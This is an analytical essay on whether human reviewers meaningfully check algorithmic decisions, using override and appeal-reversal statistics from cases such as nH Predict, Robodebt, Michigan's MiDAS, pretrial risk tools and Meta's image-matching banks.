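The override rate from this log would need careful interpretation. Managers can filter out recommendations or send them to a work group with no caseworkers, so nobody accepts or rejects them. If managers remove the worst recommendations this way, caseworkers will have fewer to reject, and a high acceptance rate would be partly due to the managers. Caseworkers can also put a recommendation on hold with no time limit. The manual forbids doing this routinely, but a caseworker with doubts might prefer it to rejecting the recommendation, and the department would have to decide how to count these holds.

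We still need the error rate. The Home Office told the requester that it checks all data and rules once a year using a random sample. Suppose such a check covered 400 recommendations and found 40 (10%) unsuitable, while the log showed that caseworkers rejected 2%. Caseworkers would then be catching at most a fifth of the errors. But the annual check may only test whether a rule selects the records it was written to select, and a rule can do that and still recommend action against someone whose record is out of date. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records had the wrong name, photograph or status, so such errors do occur, but we can't calculate their rate without the total number of records.

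On the public evidence, IPIC's design makes it harder for caseworkers to reject a recommendation than to accept one. People outside the Home Office don't know how often caseworkers reject recommendations, or how often they should. The design is a good reason to ask for both figures, but it is weak evidence of what they are.

### Judges who often disagree

American judges deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial are the usual counterexample to the idea that people defer to software. Many courts give them a risk assessment with a recommendation, and they often depart from it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found that many judges ignored the recommendations in Kentucky and Virginia, which both adopted these tools to reduce their jail populations. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that local judges departed from the pretrial services department's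 release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to the law review article *Judging Risk*.

Nobody could call that approval nominal. But a high override rate has its own limit, which mirrors the one for a low rate. Reviewers can stop at most all of the wrong recommendations, so any overrides beyond that number must be false overrides:

f ≥ (r − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose the Harris County judges rejected 660 of 1,000 recommendations to release someone, and 200 of the 1,000 were wrong. Even if the judges caught all 200, they also rejected 460 of the 800 that were right, or 57.5%. False overrides could have been rare only if most of the department's recommendations were wrong. The federal courts did not take that view, and held that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

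As with VioGén, it is hard to know how many recommendations were wrong. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. A judge who detains nearly everyone can therefore go her whole career without learning that she was wrong to override a recommendation to release someone.

Kentucky also shows how much an override rate can change. The state made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said the judges "were going back to their prior ways". Whether judges seemed to be deferring to the tool or ignoring it would therefore have depended on whether agreement was measured in 2011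 or five years later.

Mitchell and colleagues expect the opposite trend in people who supervise AI agents, with disagreement declining over time. Unlike those supervisors, the judges had been making bail decisions long before the tool became mandatory and went on making them afterwards, so they had old habits to return to. Green's evidence, and the study in which only some judges did better than the algorithm, suggest that those habits were often no better.

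#### Accepting the prediction and rejecting the advice

A judge can also override a recommendation without thinking the software made a mistake. The tool predicts how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The recommendation also depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and a judge who would accept less risk will override it even if she trusts the prediction completely. The formula counts her decision as a catch or a false override depending on whose view of acceptable risk we use to decide whether the recommendation was wrong.

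The economist Albright separated the effect of the software's recommendations from the effect of its risk predictions. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky changed the recommendations that judges saw, while the predictions stayed the same. The judges' bail decisions changed too, so the recommendations had an effect of their own.

This finding is closer to direct evidence of deference than any override rate, because only the advice changed. It comes from the same state where judges were well known for ignoring the tool, so frequent overrides and real deference can coexist. Judges may have innocent reasons to defer, however. *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed account of the research, asks whether a recommendation changes what the person making a decision stands to gain or lose from it. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge has some protection only if she followed official advice. She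 may therefore have followed it even after examining the case closely.

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, think that the way most places have introduced these tools has limited the progress they could have brought. But this evidence is not an argument for making judges follow the recommendations. The remedy depends on whether judges' overrides catch errors, and the number of overrides doesn't show whether they do.

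### Overrides that happen before the vote

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves nearly every final application but often requires changes first. It is a useful case for applying the formula because the result depends heavily on whether one counts those changes.

If, hypothetically, 10% of the government's applications should not be approved as first written, judges who override fewer than 1% catch less than a tenth of the faulty ones. If we also count the 24.4% of submissions that changed substantively as overrides, the override rate is far above the error rate, and the judges may have caught every faulty application. The same decisions are therefore evidence against the court only under the narrower definition of an override.

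The 24.4% figure also has weaknesses. In the letter reporting it to Congress, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) said it had only just begun to collect these statistics. Previously, it had said only that it sought more information or modified the terms in "a significant percentage of cases". Lawfare notes that the court left out corrections of typing errors and described the numbers as an attempt to measure what are usually informal communications. The figure also combines changes to the surveillance the court allowed with changes to the information the government supplied. A judge who asked for a missing paragraph and then approved everything could therefore be counted alongside one who halved the list of people under surveillance, though only the second clearly overrode part of the application.

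Connecticut Public (2013) points out that the letter can support a less flattering reading, in which the court works closely with the government's lawyers. On that view, the court's staff help repair applications that the judges should have refused. The number of changes would be the same on either reading, so somebody would need to check how many of the altered applications ended up permitting less surveillance than the government had first requested.

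Agencies can have informal overrides like these too. A Polish clerk who thought a jobseeker belonged in profile II had little chance of changing the profile once the program had assigned it. But she also entered the answers, and when the jobseeker's main obstacle could fit several of the 22 options, she could choose one likely to produce the profile she wanted. Spanish officers have similar discretion when they enter a frightened woman's answers. If this happens often, the official override rate understates how much people influence the outcome. An agency could check by keeping every version of the answers, including any that staff changed after seeing the score. Approval rates for coding agents can also miss this kind of influence, since a user can change her instructions until the agent proposes what she wanted.

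## Rehabilitation stays, welfare debts and whether reviewers could disagree

Poland's clerks may have changed so few profiles because they missed the program's mistakes or because the rules made it hard to correct them. Splitting the catch rate into two parts separates these explanations. If a reviewer notices a share n of the wrong recommendations and overrides a share a of those she notices, her catch rate is

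c = n × a

leaving aside errors she overrides by luck. A reviewer who defers to the machine has a low n, because she has stopped checking or trusts its judgement over her own. A reviewer whose employer penalises refusals may have a high n and a low a.

A hypothetical clerk who notices 80% of errors but overrides only a tenth of those, for fear of being penalized, corrects 8% of all errors. Training her to notice every error would raise that to 10%. Removing the penalty would raise it to 72% if she then overrode 90% of the errors she noticed. A clerk who notices only 10% of errors and overrides nearly all of those corrects about as few, but she needs training to notice more.

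An organisation can also remove the reviewer and let the software's output take effect automatically. No one then approves the decision, even nominally, though the person who receives the letter may not know that.

Staff targets, disciplinary records and written procedures can show whether reviewers were free to reject the software's recommendations, even when nobody knows its error rate.

### What nH Predict predicts

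After leaving the hospital, some older Americans move to a nursing home for daily nursing or therapy. Many of them have Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance, and depend on their insurer to keep paying for the stay. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, manages these stays through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They explain that a staff member enters a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation into a program called nH Predict, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people in a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how long the new patient will stay. It estimated 17 days for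 a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and trouble swallowing.

Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends instead on whether the particular patient still needs skilled care every day, so even an excellent estimate can be the wrong date to stop paying. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay, and that the program learns from those departures too. naviHealth has published no study of the program's accuracy, so outsiders don't know its error rate.

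UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court brief filed with sworn statements from the company's managers, describes two groups of staff who handle cases between the estimate and the end of payment. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. A coordinator may extend a stay but may not end payment. If she cannot establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who can refuse further payment.

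Keeping a patient past the predicted date is the closest thing to an override in this process, and the coordinator is the first person who can do it.

### A target of 1%

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set coordinators a goal for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and tightened it to less than 1% for 2023. The goal applies to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the program projects a total of 100 days for ten patients, they may stay 101 days between them.

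A group target is less strict than it sounds, because one patient can stay an extra week if others go home early. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it. If the program's projections were right on average, actual stays across many thousands of patients would average close to them even if nobody pressed staff to shorten a stay.

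For a single coordinator, chance matters much more. Suppose the projections are right on average, with a mean of 17 days, and actual stays typically differ from them by about eight days (a guess, though recovery times do vary widely). A coordinator with 100 patients would then exceed the 1% limit about 42% of the time by chance. With 600 patients, roughly a year's work, the figure would still be about 30%. To have a 90% chance of meeting the target with 100 patients, she would need to discharge them almost a day earlier than projected, on average. The target therefore gives her a reason to shorten stays even if the projections are right on average.

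Each override also leaves less of the 1% allowance for other patients. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom nH Predict projected 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days after that. Allowing those 16 days would use up a coordinator's whole allowance for 94 patients whose projections averaged 17 days, unless other patients left early.

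### What STAT documented and what the complaint alleges

The targets come from naviHealth's own documents, including a presentation that tracked coordinators against the 1% figure month by month. The evidence that employees were punished for missing them is less direct. Former employees told STAT that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One who gave her name, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. Her case supports the claim that missing the target had consequences, but it does not show that this alone could get someone fired.

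Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) states flatly that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who depart from the projections. One passage cites STAT for this, and another makes the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but have not yet proved. The complaint is therefore not a second, independent source for the discipline. (It also alleges that over 90% of the denials patients challenge are reversed, which is a separate matter from whether staff could disagree.)

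The complaint also goes further than STAT did, alleging that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" and let the program wholly determine patients' needs. That would mean the company had removed its reviewers. STAT mostly described reviewers who were still in their jobs, noticed problems and faced consequences if they acted on them.

Internal messages from 2021 are the best evidence that coordinators noticed errors in the projections. Coordinators in at least two states complained that medical directors had ended payment for patients whom the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If the supervisor was right, some coordinators caught errors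 that a doctor then left uncorrected by deferring to the projection. A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read the whole file.

Until November 2023, some frontline staff at naviHealth could not approve nursing home admissions for most permanent nursing home residents, or for people with certain wounds or cognitive impairments. They had to send these requests to a medical director. A current and a former employee said the doctors usually refused them. naviHealth disputed that, said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor, and said it did not know its own denial rates. One employee recalled thinking "You tied our hands so tight" when naviHealth lifted the restrictions.

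That change could have served as an experiment. If approvals of such requests jumped in the following weeks, staff had probably been recognising eligible patients all along. The comparison would be imperfect, because federal auditors were about to begin checking insurers' denials and the doctors may have become more generous too.

Company-wide denial rates are harder to interpret. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined them, and Healthcare Dive reports that the share of requests for post-hospital care that UnitedHealth denied rose from 8.7% in 2019, when it began using naviHealth, to 22.7% in 2022. But those figures concern admission to a facility, while the 1% target concerned how long people stayed. They also include rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict.

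### A guide or a decision

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for a patient's return home, and that nobody uses it to decide coverage. The company says medical directors refuse payment based on Medicare's criteria, and it denies rewarding staff for using the tool to deny care.

Some of this is plausible. A family that expects a discharge in about two weeks has time to install a ramp or arrange a carer. Several of the former employees STAT interviewed liked the program and blamed the way managers applied it.

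But the program can influence a decision without making it. UnitedHealth acknowledges in its brief that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though it says they make the final choice of date. Former staff told STAT that naviHealth directed them to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the projected day. A patient can't lose payment on day 17 if the review isn't until day 30.

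The medical directors have also seen the program's output. In 2019 one of them cited its projection of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client, and UnitedHealth did not own naviHealth at the time.

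UnitedHealth claims in its brief that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to refuse requests for admission. Allysia Druga, an executive, did not say this in the sworn statement the brief cites. She said that from 2019 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred such a request to a medical director, and that naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. A doctor could have read the report and ignored it, but the company had a procedure for producing one just when a doctor was deciding whether to refuse.

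### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the breach-of-contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In June he confirmed that the case was limited to breaches of those documents. UnitedHealth then asked to begin discovery with whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September because splitting discovery would cause delay and repeated disputes, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

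The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026) is the most useful ruling for judging the reviewers. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected UnitedHealth's argument that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. She ordered the company to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The records start about 20 months before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare how the company treated staff before and after.

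The judge also ordered UnitedHealth to produce its analyses of nH Predict, documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions, and the records of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code and underlying data. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, adds that the company must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. The judge deferred the central question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

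The disciplinary records may be of limited use to the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth told the court that personnel files do not include managers' notes and may not record why someone lost a job. The 300 cases could be more revealing, if the plaintiffs also obtain the files. They would need to know how often a review on the projected date ended with more days of care, and whether the patients who lost payment still met Medicare's criteria. Showing that payment often stopped on that date would not be enough, because coordinators scheduled reviews around it and a careful doctor can only refuse payment once a case reaches her.

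Herman (2026) reported in STAT's newsletter that UnitedHealth had until 30 March to comply. The court later extended the deadline. The dispute has since moved to money, with the plaintiffs arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to buy a proper review of their claims. On that theory, members lost money even if a careful doctor would have reached the same decision. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on a doctrine about rates filed with regulators, and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. As of 1 September, the court had not ruled on whether anyone at UnitedHealth had let the program decide.

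If the company's doctors signed every denial, the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the company used a program instead of physicians. The judge in the Cigna case read similar wording strictly and would not accept a doctor who merely pushed a button. The Minnesota court has not yet said whether it agrees. On the public evidence, naviHealth's coordinators probably faced consequences for disagreeing with nH Predict. The evidence that its doctors simply followed the program is limited to a few cases.

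### How Robodebt created debts

UnitedHealth's coordinators could at least argue for more days. Under the Australian government scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, software could calculate a welfare debt and send the demand without any official examining the case.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually holds only an annual total from each employer. When the tax and welfare records did not match, the software could recalculate every payment as though the person had earned the annual total in equal fortnightly amounts.

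A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A café worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she stays employed there but gets no shifts, and she correctly claims the full $500 each fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
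|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights with work | earned $2,000, claimed nothing | earned $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights without work | earned nothing, received $500 | earned $1,000, should have received $50 |

The software calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and issues a demand for $5,850. She owes nothing. The calculation would have been right only if she had earned about the same every fortnight, and people who move in and out of benefits usually don't.

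Before the scheme, a compliance officer looked into a mismatch like this one. The officer could ask the café for payslips, using legal powers if necessary, and work out the earnings for each fortnight separately. From 2016 the department sent people letters telling them to check their income online. It stopped routinely asking employers and left people to find payslips that might be several years old. If they did not reply, or could not find the evidence, the software used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

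Officials still answered telephone calls, could see documents already on a person's file, and could recalculate a debt if somebody challenged it. But in the fully automated cases, they had no recommendation to reject before the demand went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the errors and wrote to the head of the department about them in early 2017. In the formula's terms, she had a high n, but the department had left her no way to act on it.

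#### Would a signature have helped?

The royal commission into Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that removing people from the process had been a key factor in the harm. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts. In 2021 a federal judge put the total demanded from some 433,000 people at about $1.76 billion.

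Requiring an official to approve each debt would have changed little on its own. An official who saw only the annual total, the benefit payments and the average could not have told the café worker from someone who really had earned $1,000 every fortnight. She would have approved both debts, and her approval would have been nominal. The officer's search for payslips had protected people under the old system. Without that search, a signature would mainly have made the debts look more reliable.

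The legal problem was similar. An average was not evidence of what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight, so a debt based only on an average was unlawful even if the amount was correct. Officials could not have fixed this by being more careful unless they also got better evidence.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan is the only one of these cases that allows a comparison between fraud findings that software made alone and those in which staff took part. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for mismatches between what unemployed people and their employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer checked. If they did not answer in time, MiDAS could classify the case as fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a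 penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants who sued also alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's wages.

The agency stopped making findings by software alone in August 2015. It later reviewed its own work and reported the results in 2017.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
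|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Involving staff appeared to roughly halve the error rate, but the figures are also consistent with staff having done much better than that or nothing at all.

Suppose the accusations staff reviewed were wrong as often as those MiDAS made alone, so that out of every 100, 85 were wrong and 15 were right. If staff approved all 15 right ones, and 44% of the accusations they approved were wrong, they must also have approved about 12 wrong ones. They would then have stopped about 73 of the 85 wrong accusations, or about 86%. If they also rejected some of the right ones, they must have stopped a higher share of the wrong ones.

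If the cases reaching staff were instead better from the start, with 44% of the accusations in them wrong before anyone looked, staff could have approved every accusation and produced exactly the same table with a catch rate of zero.

The cases staff handled probably did differ from those MiDAS decided alone. MiDAS could decide a case without staff when a person had not replied, and it treated silence as a sign of guilt. Staff were presumably more likely to handle cases in which the person had answered or an employer had supplied details. Better evidence may therefore explain some of the gap, and a better program might have used that evidence too. The agency's category of "some" human involvement could also include both clerks who weighed the evidence and clerks who only moved the file along.

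Another pair of figures suggests how much the mix of cases can matter. An earlier review found that 93% of 22,427 findings made by MiDAS alone were wrong. If those cases are among the 40,195 in the later review, about 74% of the remaining ones were wrong. The error rate would then differ by 19 percentage points between two groups of cases decided without staff involvement, almost half the gap that one might credit to human judgement.

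Even on the most generous reading, the staff were not an adequate safeguard. Nearly half the people the agency accused of fraud in cases an employee helped decide had been wrongly accused. Staff could have caught 86% of the errors and still produced this result if 85% of the fraud flags they received were wrong. In that case, the sensible remedy is to repair the software.

The agency could have determined how much its staff contributed by counting the cases they closed without finding fraud. Its review covered only fraud findings, so it left out every accusation that an employee had stopped. If staff had received the same mix of cases as MiDAS and caught 86% of the errors, they would have had to close about 62,000 cases to end up with 22,589 findings. If they closed only 5,000, they caught at most a third of the wrong accusations, even if all 5,000 people were innocent.

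## Reversals on appeal in content moderation and insurance

Michigan's agency learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong by re-examining them, but most organisations find out only when somebody appeals. Critics therefore often cite a high reversal rate as proof that nobody properly checked the decisions the first time. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* against UnitedHealth alleges that over 90% of patients' denials are reversed. It presents this as evidence of "the lack of human review" and of the inaccuracy of nH Predict, the program that projects how long patients will stay in care.

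If an insurer's staff reverse four out of five appealed decisions, it is fair to ask how closely they looked the first time. But people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have much stronger cases than those who don't.

### What a reversal rate can prove

Suppose the railway company refuses 1,000 claims, 50 passengers appeal, and the company reverses 40 of those 50 refusals, a reversal rate of 80%. Perhaps only 100 of the 1,000 refusals (10%) were wrong, and 40 of the 100 passengers wrongly refused appealed, along with 10 of the 900 rightly refused. Or perhaps 800 refusals (80%) were wrong, and one passenger in twenty appealed whether or not the refusal was right, which also gives 40 justified appeals and 10 unjustified ones. The company's records would be the same in both cases.

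The records do set limits. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the reversal rate and w the share of all denials that are wrong. If appeals always reach the right answer, every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The denials that nobody appealed could all have been right or all have been wrong, so

a × r ≤ w ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

For the railway company, this means that between 4% and 99% of refusals were wrong.

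The best American figures come from Medicare Advantage. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of these (about 380,000). At least 9.3% of all denials were therefore wrong, and the share could be as high as 97.8% if every denial that wasn't appealed was also wrong.

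#### Narrowing the range

People are presumably more likely to appeal when the insurer is wrong, because a doctor's office knows roughly which cases it can win and has little reason to spend time on the others. If so, wrong denials make up a larger share of appealed denials than of all denials, which means w cannot exceed the reversal rate. The range for Medicare Advantage would then shrink to between 9% and 81%.

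The assumption could fail for very sick people. The complaint against UnitedHealth argues that patients recovering from serious illness are often too impaired to appeal, and patients who badly need care may be less able to appeal than those who could manage without it. Doctors and relatives can appeal on a patient's behalf, which reduces the problem, but not every patient has someone to do so.

The lower limit is also somewhat uncertain. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. If the doctor's office supplied them only on appeal, the patient still had to wait for treatment, but the denial may have been right on the evidence the insurer had, and a more careful reviewer would have made the same decision. If half of the reversals happened for that reason, the lower limit on denials that the first reviewer should have stopped would fall to about 4.6%.

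Even an exact value for w would not give the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials that its software recommended, and 100 are wrong. If the software made only those 100 wrong recommendations, the reviewers caught none. If it made 500, they caught 400, or 80%. KFF's figures also combine denials that software recommended with denials that staff reached on their own, so they don't measure how well people check software.

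#### The 2025 figures

The newest data are less useful because insurers don't have to publish how many people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, a percentage that a federal rule now requires them to publish. If people appealed as often as in 2024, at least 7.7% of the denials were wrong, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm this. The federal government has proposed requiring insurers to publish the number of appeals as well.

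The fall from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that insurers improved, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six companies and KFF weighted it by enrollment. An insurer with many members and few appeals therefore counts heavily.

In the 2025 data, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 43% in the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage could reflect better appeals rather than worse initial decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that this gives insurers a reason to examine the first appeal closely. Where fewer denials are reversed,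 whoever hears the appeal could also be approving them without much thought.

Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51%. Members appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so at least 0.8% of all its denials were wrong. For CVS, where members appealed 19.9% and the company reversed more than half of those, the minimum is about 10%. Much of the gap between these two minimums comes from how often people appealed. An insurer could lower its minimum by making appeals harder, without correcting any mistakes.

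### The 90% and 80% claims about insurers' software

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth claim a reversal rate of more than 90% on appeal, which they have not yet proved. In the opening of their complaint, they go further and say that the program has "a 90% error rate". The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, repeated the error-rate claim alongside the complaint's other statistic, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

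The appeal rate and the reversal rate together reveal little about how many denials were wrong. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, a range that includes both 1% and 90%.

The complaint's 0.2% describes Marketplace customers, not nH Predict's patients. It comes from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* (Pollitz, Lo and colleagues, 2023), which counted 90,599 appeals against more than 48 million denied claims. Only about 2% of the reasons insurers gave for those denials concerned medical necessity. Many of the other reasons, such as the plan not covering the service, have little in common with a decision to stop paying for someone's nursing home. Placing the 0.2% next to the 90% also hides that insurers upheld 59% of the denials that Marketplace customers appealed.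 KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* found a similar pattern, with people appealing fewer than 1% of denials and insurers upholding 56% of those appealed.

The same 0.2% appears in the *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Joanne Barrows and four others filed against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, and in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna. But Cigna itself estimated that 5% of people would appeal denials made by PxDx, its system for refusing claims whose codes don't match.

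The Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5% is a better guess for nH Predict. With a reversal rate of 90%, it would put the share of wrong denials between about 10% and 99%. But the 11.5% rate is for prior authorization requests, and nH Predict is best known for its part in ending payment for patients already in a nursing home. Those patients appeal to an outside body and may have only days to do so.

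#### Patients who lost their appeals

The complaint's examples fit poorly with a reversal rate above 90%. The first five patients it describes appealed nine denials, and only two were reversed at the first attempt. Frank Perry, who had repeated falls after a head injury, lost three appeals in one year. These cases are not good evidence that the true rate is low, because patients who win their appeals have less reason to sue. The sample is therefore biased toward failed appeals, the opposite of the bias in the sample behind the 90% figure.

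Glennette Kell's case shows why even a successful appeal can be hard to count. After leg surgery, she appealed the end of her nursing home coverage, and an outside reviewer restored it on 27 September 2023. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before. She appealed again after a further notice in October and lost. A tally of denials would show one reversal out of two, although Kell says she paid about $10,000 herself.

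The plaintiffs also allege that when an appeal reaches a federal administrative judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay in order to keep its methods out of court. If they are right, a reversal at that stage shows only that UnitedHealth chose not to defend the denial. The denial might have been wrong, or defending it might have cost more than paying. The allegation therefore weakens the plaintiffs' use of the reversal rate as a measure of the program's errors. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit has no merit.

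#### Cigna's 80%

The figure of about 80% often quoted against Cigna comes from appeals in its Medicare Advantage plans, not from PxDx. ProPublica traced it to a letter from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee examining the company. She wrote that members of those plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She added that the numbers would suggest a problem with PxDx "if these figures are at all illustrative" of Cigna's other insurance. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* dropped that qualification and, in an account of PxDx, reported the 80% as the share of appealed denials that Cigna's customers overturned.

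For the Medicare Advantage denials, the lower and upper limits on the share that were wrong are 16% and 96%. That lower limit is the highest in the table, and it is grounds for serious criticism of how Cigna handled those requests. The reversal rate for PxDx is unknown. If 5% of patients appealed, as Cigna expected, and every appeal succeeded, that would prove only that 5% of the denials were wrong.

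| Denials | Share appealed | Reversal rate | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Government-run Medicare, advance approval, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Marketplace claims, 2021 | 0.19% | 41% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| nH Predict, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
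| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% |

Appeal statistics also omit some of the corrections to PxDx refusals. If a doctor's office resubmits a claim with a new code, as Cigna suggests, and Cigna pays, the statistics don't change. Counting these resubmissions would help, but some would reflect a mistake by the doctor's office that nobody at Cigna could have noticed from the codes.

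### How platforms flag posts

Social media companies remove far more posts than people could read, so software does most of the moderation. One common tool is a classifier, a program trained on earlier decisions to estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. A platform can automatically remove posts with very high scores and send less certain ones to a human moderator, who approves or overrides the classifier's suggestion.

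Platforms also keep databases of images and videos they have already judged. Meta, which owns Facebook, calls them Media Matching Service banks. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, explains how they work. Software converts an image into a string of data called a hash and stores it in a bank linked to a particular rule, such as the one on hate speech. When another post contains a matching image, the software can delete it, cover it with a warning, or leave it alone if the bank holds images Meta has cleared. It can check new posts as people upload them or search old ones. A match can also guide moderators reviewing the image, which may help them but could encourage automation bias.

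The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a digital rights group, noted in a comment to the Board that Meta publishes little about these banks. Meta also takes part in a hash database that several companies share to detect terrorist material, and CDT could not tell whether Meta keeps that database separate from its own banks.

People make decisions early in this process. Moderators choose which images to bank, and for the banks on dangerous organisations, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before it adds an image. The software can then remove matching posts without human review until a user appeals. Banking an image therefore works like approving a batch of removals before most of the posts exist. If the two reviewers take a minute each, their two minutes of review cover every existing and future copy of the image.

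Moderators usually spend no time on the individual posts in such removals, so measuring review time per post is of little use. The more important questions are whether the original reviewers would have stopped a wrong entry and whether somebody corrects one that gets through.

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the post because the cartoon matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the post, and nobody had reported it.

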